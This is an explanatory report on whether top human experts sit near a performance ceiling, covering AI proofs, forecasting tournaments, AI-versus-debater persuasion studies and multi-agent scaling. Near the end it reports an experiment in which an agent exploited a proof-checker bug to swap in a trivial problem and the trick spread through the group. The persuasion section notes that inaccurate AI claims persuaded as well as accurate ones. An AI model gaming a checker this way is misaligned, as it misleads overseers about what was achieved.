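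Other important proofs seem less original. One reader whom Leech and colleagues quote found "nothing much" new in the paper on the zeros of the zeta function. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular properties. Still, the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving the result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. A proof can evidently do what experts thought impossible without containing much they would call new.

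Moshkovitz's comment counts against the claim that AI can only recombine existing ideas, but a new construction does not become a new concept until other people adopt it, which takes time. Group theory, for example, gave mathematicians a way of thinking that they later used in chemistry, physics and cryptography. Aaronson believes that the October papers contain "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could use for many purposes once they understand them. Leech and colleagues had already found a follow-up to the paper on the zeta function, but it is too early to know which of the ideas will last.

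### If the aim is understanding

In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, criticised AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems but calls solving them only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. This view predates the dispute about AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Bill Thurston as saying that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

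Part of this objection is about what mathematics is for, and that part could be right even if AI did all of the work better than people. A machine can't understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true on someone's behalf, any more than it can enjoy a concert for them. This is a reason for people to keep doing mathematics, but it isn't evidence that they are close to a ceiling.

The objection also covers abilities that the 2026 results didn't test, such as explaining a proof. By late November, AI had done worse at explaining the proof than at finding it. Rubinstein's guide was incomplete even though three AI systems had helped to write it. But the guide was only two days old, and Anthropic's much shorter version of the proof followed within the week, so this gap may close quickly.

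Choosing good questions is another such ability. Nicholas Williams, responding to the October release, pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. People had posed the best-known problems that AI solved, and had spent decades learning which were worth solving. Wilton likewise calls open problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries. An AI given the Riemann hypothesis as its goal already had the benefit of Riemann's insight that the zeros were important. The evidence therefore supports little more than djbinder's description of AI as superhuman "at finding solutions".

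### What a proof checker makes possible

The results in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, mainly because a computer can check a proof. An AI can try thousands of approaches and discard every one that fails, and developers can reward only the proofs that pass. Mathematics is like Go in this way, since a program can always determine the winner of a game.

AI has also made checking proofs much faster. People used to spend years turning long proofs into code that a computer could verify. Quanta Magazine reports that a large group of Anthropic's agents did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and that agents could do it in 30 hours by November. The startup Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood. It found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

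Suppose an AI solves one in ten of the problems it attempts and gives a convincing wrong answer to the rest. A proof checker would reject all the wrong answers. But in a field without one, an expert reviewer might accept 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer would accept 95 right ones and 180 wrong ones, so about 35% of the accepted answers would be right. If the developers trained the AI on the accepted answers, they would reward more wrong answers than right ones. The AI could therefore be superhuman in mathematics but of little use in a field where answers can't be checked as reliably.

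The Riemann proof therefore doesn't show that AI is close to surpassing the best historians, doctors or company directors, and AI's poor results on METR's judgement tasks are another reason not to assume so. It would be just as wrong to infer that people are near the limit in those fields. Mathematicians couldn't know how much better a problem solver could be until one came along, and an equally large gap would be harder to notice in fields where nobody can reliably check the answers.

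Many fields fall between these extremes. Software tests catch many errors but not all, and a chemist can measure whether a new catalyst works. AI could learn from such results much as it learns from a proof checker, but more slowly where each result takes weeks in a laboratory or years in a clinical trial.

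## Are forecasting and persuasion limited by the world rather than by skill?

Even a perfect problem solver might do little better than a skilled person at forecasting or persuasion, because events may depend on chance and people may not want to change their minds. Mathematicians, by contrast, can keep working on a conjecture until somebody settles it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a prediction on this kind of limit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

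### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, which they attribute to speed. But they think speed is irrelevant in most areas, and that AI could outperform people by so much on only a few real-world tasks. On many of the rest, they expect a high "irreducible error" (error from randomness in the events themselves) and think human performance is "essentially near that limit".

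They named two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting, particularly if the humans worked in teams, and especially if they had simple automated tools.

That last phrase makes the second prediction much narrower than a claim about persuasion in general. Narayanan and Kapoor call the phrase critical, and criticise experiments in which people lose little or nothing by being persuaded. In one of their examples, people could give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do without any pressure. The wording of both predictions was still the same in August 2026.

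They also admit that the predictions are imprecise. It isn't clear how much allowance to make for what they consider minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events they call 70% likely do happen.)

### How noise enters a forecaster's score

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

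Suppose that an event has a probability *q*, given all the available evidence, and a forecaster says *p*. On average,

Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is noise, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the forecaster's error. If *q* is 70%, a perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect to score 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.22, and one who says 50% can expect 0.25. Noise makes up most of the score in each case, so luck can easily hide a difference in skill unless there are many questions.

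But the noise term can shrink when a forecaster knows or understands more. Suppose somebody works out that half of these "70%" events really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance. Their expected score is then the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17, which is lower than the 0.21 that everybody else would have thought was the limit.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems. The median member of the public once ranked second on it, behind the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*.

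In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters too (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. Its lead was well within the margin of error.

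Good Judgment, a company that provides forecasts by superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. They had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments show that teams do better. Some AI systems may also just copy prediction markets. When researchers showed GPT-4.5, an older model, the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

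These are fair objections, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. But the forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid most of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answers the same new questions as the AI bots. The Pros have three days per question and can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hides from the bots. The bots can search the internet, though, so they might still find betting odds on similar questions.

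For each question, Metaculus scores the bot team by dividing the probability it gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts the average score back into a ratio.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' probability as a share of the Pros' |
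|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

Good Judgment cited these tournaments as evidence that the Pros still led "by a large margin". Their lead was large until mid-2025, but in both 2026 tournaments it was too small to distinguish from luck. The spring comparison used only 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to +2.37 (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*). The best individual Pros may still be ahead of the best individual bots, since nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in the spring and four did so in the summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

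Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI. In the spring, people took the top two places and a bot came third. By August 20, a bot led the summer contest and AI held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies in the contest, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

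Scott Alexander reviewed the evidence in July in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He judged that the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart, but guessed that bots were slightly better in finance and people slightly better at everything else. One founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the AI forecasts better than the best people, because the AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person might need several hours to find one.

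The prediction about forecasting has held so far. No comparison with a current team of trained people shows AI meaningfully ahead, though the tournaments don't test the exact claim because they mix geopolitics with questions about business, science and sport. There is much less evidence for the reason behind the prediction, that people are near the limit. The bots closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year, and we would also expect to see them nearly level with people if they were about to overtake them.

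### Choosing between new ventures

AI has already outperformed the people tested at predicting which technology projects would raise more money from the public. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and two colleagues studied 30 fundraising projects that had launched after the AI models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have read about the results. The models compared the projects in pairs and predicted which would raise more, and the researchers compared their rankings with those of 346 managers and three investors.

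*AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) reports that the best people picked the winner in about three of every five pairs of ventures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly four of five. Adding human judgement to the AI's made the predictions worse. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 30 projects. The managers who took part were not superforecasters, so the result doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. But guessing would get half the pairs right, so anyone who had seen only the human results might have concluded that new ventures are nearly unpredictable.

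### How much room is left above the best forecasters?

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks there may be little room to forecast better than the best people do. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football games and 6% for films' box-office takings. If thousands of people with money at stake can barely improve on a simple formula, the formula may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted.

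Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that a small percentage can be a large gain. In the football data, the market's advantage over the formula was half as large as the benefit of knowing the two teams' records. Sport is also unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Good forecasters beat a 50% guess by about 0.04 Brier points in the football data, but the Metaculus Pros beat it by about 0.13. The Pros' Brier score was therefore about 0.12. A perfect score is 0, so a better forecaster could gain at most another 0.12, and noise must account for some of that.

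Alexander tries to estimate the limit by analogy. On his scale, Pros score about 35, the world's best team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it improved by as much as one outstanding team, Samotsvety, improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. An analogy with chess, where programs can now give a top player a head start worth more than two pawns, puts it at 85.

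These scores mean that if a market run by very good forecasters put an event at 50% and the event then happened, the three imagined AIs would on average have forecast 54%, 56% and 62%. Alexander considers this an exciting improvement but not a miracle, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

The analogies illustrate different amounts of room for improvement in forecasting, but we can't use them to work out how much there is. Each one assumes that forecasting resembles something else, and the chess comparison is the weakest because chess has no chance events. The conversion to percentages is still useful because it shows that AI could become clearly superhuman at forecasting without making the future look much less uncertain to its users.

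### Why chaos limits the returns to skill

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Weather is the standard example. If an error doubles at a steady rate,

length of useful forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Halving the starting error then extends a useful forecast by only two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely halves the error about ten times (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which adds about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. The real gain may be smaller, because errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones.

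A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements can't avoid this. It might build a better model of the atmosphere, but once the model is good, the measurements limit the forecast's accuracy. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues on these grounds that intelligence is useful only up to a point, since good decisions depend on predicting their results.

Kaj Sotala discusses Lawrence's argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) and accepts that such limits are real, but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. In the forecasting tournaments where Philip Tetlock first identified superforecasters, they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. If political forecasts worked like the weather example, predicting 200 days further ahead would require starting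 errors about 10³⁰ times smaller. The superforecasters had no such advantage in information, so they must have made better use of the evidence, and chaos can't have been holding the others back.

Chaos also affects some questions far more than others. Nobody can predict the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but that day will almost certainly be warmer than the same day in January. Similarly, a forecaster who could not have foreseen the attacks of September 11, 2001, might still have predicted on September 12 that the United States would threaten the Taliban.

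In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that predicting political events in the long term "is simply impossible", because Tetlock had found that experts were no better at it than newspaper readers. Nobody could have predicted the sex of the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao, they argued, yet the twentieth century would have been very different if those eggs had been female. A few years later, in the first year of Tetlock's tournaments, superforecasters did better than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.125 against 0.185. (Tetlock uses a version of the score that is twice as large.) Most of those questions looked months ahead, not decades, so Kahneman and Klein may still be right about the long term. But Tetlock's earlier finding was little evidence of what better forecasters could do over shorter periods.

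### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion must have some limit too, because no argument convinces everyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people are near that limit. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The table gives the average change towards the persuader's side, compared with participants who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

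| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13–14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations, but their results didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also estimated each persuader's ability, and the best person scored 9.9, about four points below the AI.

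The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

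Narayanan and Kapoor called speed an important human limitation but thought it rarely mattered outside tasks like chess. It mattered a great deal in these conversations. They could answer that slow typing, like limited patience, is a minor weakness they meant to allow for. Their claim about people's underlying skill could then stand, but the AI still changed people's minds about one and a half times as much as the champions did.

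The AI was also better at persuading people to donate small sums. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

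### Getting people to listen

Skill at persuasion only matters if people listen. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who had all chosen to take part, and note that such long text conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

A chatbot that had to wait for users to bring up politics might have few chances to persuade them, and greater skill at arguing might do little to change that. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. An AI that beats every champion debater in a 14-minute conversation may therefore have little influence on people who never agree to talk to it.

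AI can now meaningfully outdo trained people at persuasion, at least in text conversations with strangers. People may still do better face to face, or with somebody who already trusts them. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, which these experiments hardly test. People lose nothing by changing an opinion, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a £20 donation as too easy a test. A better test would have AI and experienced salespeople try to sell an overpriced warranty to people spending their own money, though researchers would have to find an ethical way to run it.

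### Telling a task limit from a shortage of ability

If the world sets the limit, the best people, teams and AI systems should all reach about the same score and stay there when they get more time, computing power or help. Human scores alone can wrongly suggest such a limit, because people share the same weaknesses. In the persuasion experiments, every group of people scored between about 5 and 10 points, and hardly anybody stood out within a group, but an AI that could write faster scored 13 or 14. When people and AI both had to write about 50 words at a time, they scored about the same, so there may be a limit on what anyone can achieve at that pace.

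In forecasting, teams of people and teams of bots now score nearly the same, as they would if the task limited them both. But some of the bots clearly had room to improve. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eight AI models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version forecast better in all eight cases. If the best bots also improve with more reasoning, they haven't reached a limit either.

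Agreement is also weak evidence if the forecasters aren't independent. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. The systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three may have made the best forecast the evidence allows, or they may have relied on the same articles and reasoned in the same way.

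Metaculus could learn more by comparing the teams' individual forecasts as well as their total scores. If two forecasters give probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the same event, then

Brier score of their average forecast = average of their Brier scores − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²/4

Suppose the Pros often say 60% when the bots say 80%, and the two teams have equal scores overall. Forecasting 70% on those questions would beat both teams by 0.01 per question, however the events turn out, so neither team could have been at the limit. If both were at the limit, they would give nearly the same probabilities, and combining their forecasts would gain almost nothing.

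Forecasting errors that keep going in the same direction also suggest a lack of skill, since noise should produce errors in both directions. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. One surprise doesn't prove that the 5% estimate was wrong, but repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that people and AI are making the same mistake.

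AI may also have more to learn about conditional forecasts, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts there still considered it worse than the top superforecasters. People's lead on conditional questions shows that AI systems have not reached a limit on them, whatever explains the tie on ordinary questions.

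Alexander expects the ordinary questions to settle the matter by mid-2028. If new models keep improving at other kinds of reasoning but remain level with the Pros, and combining the two doesn't help, Narayanan and Kapoor will probably have been right about forecasting. A clear and lasting lead for the bots on geopolitical questions would show they were wrong.

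## If each AI system stopped at human level, would many fast copies go further?

Suppose that no AI system ever became better than a good human expert at any task. Companies could still run such a system faster than human thought, make millions of copies and let the copies share what they learned. Genewein and colleagues suggest that groups of these systems might become superhuman through scale alone. How far they would get depends on how well problems divide among them and how much of the work has to wait for events in the outside world.

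### Six advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI systems have over people, all of which grow with more computing power:

- They take in and produce information faster. Language models can already read several books in seconds.
- They think faster on better hardware, and can follow many lines of thought at once.
- They can remember far more than a person, and keep far more in mind at the same time.
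- They can move to a faster or more efficient computer, whereas a person is stuck with one brain.
- Their operators can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause or restart the copies at will.
- The copies can share experience directly.

People can't copy a trained mind or directly merge what they have each learned. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, and the next scientist has to start from the beginning. A copy of an AI scientist is fully trained as soon as it starts running. Identical copies can also learn together. Each copy computes how its experience should change the numbers in its network, and a computer averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. If a thousand copies each spent a day on a different legal case, every copy could in principle have learned from all thousand cases by the end of the day.

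Sharing has limits, because a record of somebody else's actions may not be enough to learn how to act. For example, doctors might prescribe a drug only after a blood test that the record leaves out. A system that learned from the record could prescribe the drug without a test, then treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient has the disease the drug treats.

Groups of AI systems could also organise themselves differently from human companies. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, so large companies pass information through layers of managers, and some of it gets lost. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee.

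### From a thousand copies to a hundred million

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth in computing power per dollar (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times) to get 11.25, then round down. If the first human-level systems were so expensive that only 1,000 could run at once, 10,000 could run a year later and 100 million after five years. The same computing power could instead run a million at a hundred times the speed.

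The result depends heavily on which of the three factors keep growing.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Copies after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10× | 100 million |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5× | 1.8 million |
| Hardware only | 1.5× | 7,600 |

Spending is probably the hardest to sustain, since growing 2.5-fold a year would multiply it almost 100 times in five years. According to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, growth in computing is likely to continue until 2030, but the clusters that train the leading models would by then cost over $100 billion each. But Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year, which would turn 1,000 copies into almost 10 billion in five years.

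A superintelligence has to outperform a large group of experts, such as 20,000 people working on one problem for ten years. At 2,000 hours a year each, they put in 400 million hours, which a hundred million copies would match in four hours. But most of the experts' work builds on earlier work, and a hundred million people with four hours each would make little progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Higher speed helps more than extra copies here. At a hundred times human speed, 20,000 copies could each do ten years of work in a little over eight days, in the same order as the experts. This works only if the problem requires nothing but thought.

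### Experiments that nobody can hurry

If *w* is the share of a project's time that nobody can shorten, and everything else goes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a ten-year project includes one year of experiments, so *w* is 0.1. Thinking ten times faster shortens the project to 1.9 years, and thinking a hundred times faster shortens it to about 1.1 years. Even with unlimited thinking speed, the experiments still take a year, so the project can't go more than ten times faster. If experiments take half the time, the limit is a factor of two.

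One reason to expect AI to speed up mathematics more than biology is that biologists have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, while mathematicians rarely have to wait for anything. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate living things, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace watching them in real time. Manufacturing also takes time, so a better chip design is of little use until someone has built the factory to make it.

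More copies help when experiments can run side by side. With enough funding, a thousand laboratories can test a thousand compounds at once. But copies can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, or a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. They might reduce the number of experiments needed by planning them better and analysing the results more thoroughly, so *w* isn't completely fixed.

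### Ideas become harder to find

Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of progress in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, much of the growth in the number of copies would only keep progress from slowing.

Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers would be far easier to add than human ones. A company could run 18 times as many within hours by diverting computing power from other work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company could run that many at no extra cost after about a year and three months.

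This is a good reply, but faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that the number of components on a chip doubled every two years for 44 years, while the number of researchers needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold. Each of the 22 doublings then needed about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the final number of researchers had been working from the start, and the pace depended only on their number, the 22 doublings would have taken about 14 years instead of 44. By the end, progress would have slowed to the original pace of one doubling every two years. A fixed number of copies would therefore make fast progress at first and then slow down, and keeping up the faster pace would require more and more copies.

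### What happens when researchers add agents?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models such as GPT-5. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table gives average success rates for four of the task sets.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
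|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

In financial analysis, the agents could research different parts of a question at the same time, but in the Minecraft tasks each step depended on the one before. To make one type of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check which materials were available, though every agent could already see them. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up part of the budget.

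Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. This may not hold for groups of expert-level systems, even though each system would succeed at most ordinary tasks alone. The study's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and the study tested how best to divide a fixed budget, whereas a company with a hundred million copies would have far more computing power than a company with one.

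Bigger teams of agents aren't always better, even with a larger budget. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents on command-line tasks. Cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents, but performance peaked at fewer than seven. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) added identical agents to a team and found that the best number depended on the task. Li attributes the decline beyond that number to the effort of coordination.

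Discussion between agents can also make results worse. In one task from *The Interaction Tax* (2026), agents had to find a short round trip through many points. Agents that worked on a solution together produced trips 5% to 7% longer than the best of several independent attempts.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model tend to be wrong about the same things, so asking more of them adds little. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a standard formula from survey statistics:

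effective number of agents = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents are always wrong together. The effective number of agents never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however large *N* becomes.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents that used the same model. Ten of them were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a hundred million would be worth less than 1.5. In a simulated prediction market, ten agents were right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Agents that used different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten were worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

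Letting copies debate can make them even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave 30 copies of a small model a set of arithmetic problems. The copies ended up with the equivalent of about six different answers when they only reconsidered their own, but 1.8 when they saw each other's. Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, but the copies gained almost as much from reconsidering their own answers.

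Using different kinds of agent helps more than adding identical ones. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. These experiments also used small models, so the exact numbers may not apply to leading models.

Shared errors can have practical consequences. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that wrote code together overlooked similar security flaws. In a hiring task, one biased agent made the others biased, and they stayed biased after the researchers removed it. Copies also can't extract more information from a source than it contains. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows mathematically that when many agents read the same evidence, errors in that evidence and errors the agents share don't average out.

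This matters most when agents pool their opinions on one question. If a computer can check the answers, only one copy needs to be right, so 10,000 independent attempts would almost certainly solve a problem even if each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance. Extra attempts wouldn't help with a problem that no copy could ever solve. But human experts share blind spots too, so the opinions of 20,000 of them wouldn't be fully independent either.

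### Judging work that no person can judge

Without a reliable way to check answers, somebody has to pick out the good ones, and extra copies don't make this easier. If one attempt in 10,000 solves a problem and one in 100 is a convincing mistake, about 99% of the convincing answers will be wrong, however many copies there are.

Large groups are also good at finding weaknesses in an automatic judge. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. The researchers thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been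 able to punish it or call in a person.

Genewein and colleagues consider how to measure general ability above the human level an unsolved problem. AI systems could compete with each other, as chess engines do, or set problems for each other. Researchers could also judge the systems by real achievements, such as scientific discoveries, but these are rare and slow to arrive, so evaluating the work can take longer than doing it.

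### Does the outside world set a speed limit?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed whether AI can learn real jobs without doing them. Narayanan argued that AI agents have to learn how to handle unusual cases inside real organisations. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects, especially when mistakes are expensive. Narayanan found AI research tools more useful than shopping agents because a research tool only writes a report, while a shopping agent spends money.

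Cotra replied that AI might transfer skills from settings where practice is easy. After ten million attempts at various video games, a system might need only 10,000 real examples to learn a lawyer's work, instead of ten million. Companies could also improve their AI mainly by using it internally, then release a very flexible system into a world that had seen few earlier versions. Narayanan considered this unlikely because so much of the learning has to come from deployment, and he expected the effects outside AI companies to be gradual even then.

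They also disagreed about why agents were unreliable. Narayanan thought reliability was a separate problem from capability and would probably take a long time to solve. Cotra thought agents lacked a few particular abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from little data, and could become reliable quickly once they had them.

Narayanan named several results that would be persuasive, such as an AI that learned to drive or plan weddings almost entirely in a laboratory, or AI companies quickly handing broad decisions to their own systems. Cotra hoped, but wasn't confident, that AI would need a lot of data for every job, because dangers would then appear in milder forms first.

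The evidence since then is mixed. AI surpassed mathematicians at solving famous problems without working in mathematics departments, which supports Cotra's view for problems whose answers a computer can check. But when six leading models were given real work from Epoch AI's staff, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Narayanan would have predicted.

Copying weakens Narayanan's argument where feedback comes quickly. A million copies that shared their lessons would gain a million days of experience every day, so they could soon meet most of the unusual cases in a common job. But if trials last two years, the copies couldn't learn any sooner whether a legal strategy works. They would also need a million employers willing to take them on. The economist Tyler Cowen notes that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and he expects strong AI to spread faster,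 but not within a year or two. Slow adoption would delay the benefits of AI and the lessons it could learn from use, but it wouldn't limit how well AI could solve problems in the meantime.

### Which problems yield to more workers?

More copies and faster copies help with different kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | More copies | Faster copies |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate problems | Help in proportion | Help in proportion |
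| One problem with many possible approaches and a reliable check | Help, with diminishing returns | Help |
| A long chain of steps that depend on each other | Hardly help | Help |
| A forecast from fixed evidence | Hardly help if they share errors | Help until they have used the evidence well |
| A series of slow experiments | Hardly help | Hardly help |

The mathematical results of 2026 include examples of the first two kinds. Almost all of OpenAI's October results came from single agents working on separate problems, so twice as many agents could have attempted twice as many problems. OpenAI used 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, though nobody knows how many were needed.

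Competition is another case where more workers may not help. Narayanan doubted that an AI could be good at running companies in general, because success means outdoing rivals, who could use the same AI. Extra copies would therefore give no company a lasting lead. Cotra agreed that the standard for success would rise, but pointed out that human managers might then be unable to compete unless they let AI make their decisions.

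Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI would stop at exactly human level only if several obstacles all proved impossible to overcome. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to stop short of human level or to move fairly smoothly beyond it. Their argument is strongest for mathematics and much of software, where copies can work at full speed and a computer can check their work. In medicine, copies no better than today's experts could still make research several times faster, but they would spend most of their time waiting for results.

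## How does a belief about the ceiling change forecasts of superhuman reasoning?

Forecasting superhuman reasoning means estimating how long AI will take to match the best human experts, and how long it will then take to become clearly better than them. Someone who believes in a ceiling near human level may expect AI to match the experts soon but never clearly surpass them. Two people can therefore agree that AI will match the best experts by 2030 but disagree about whether it will ever go much further.

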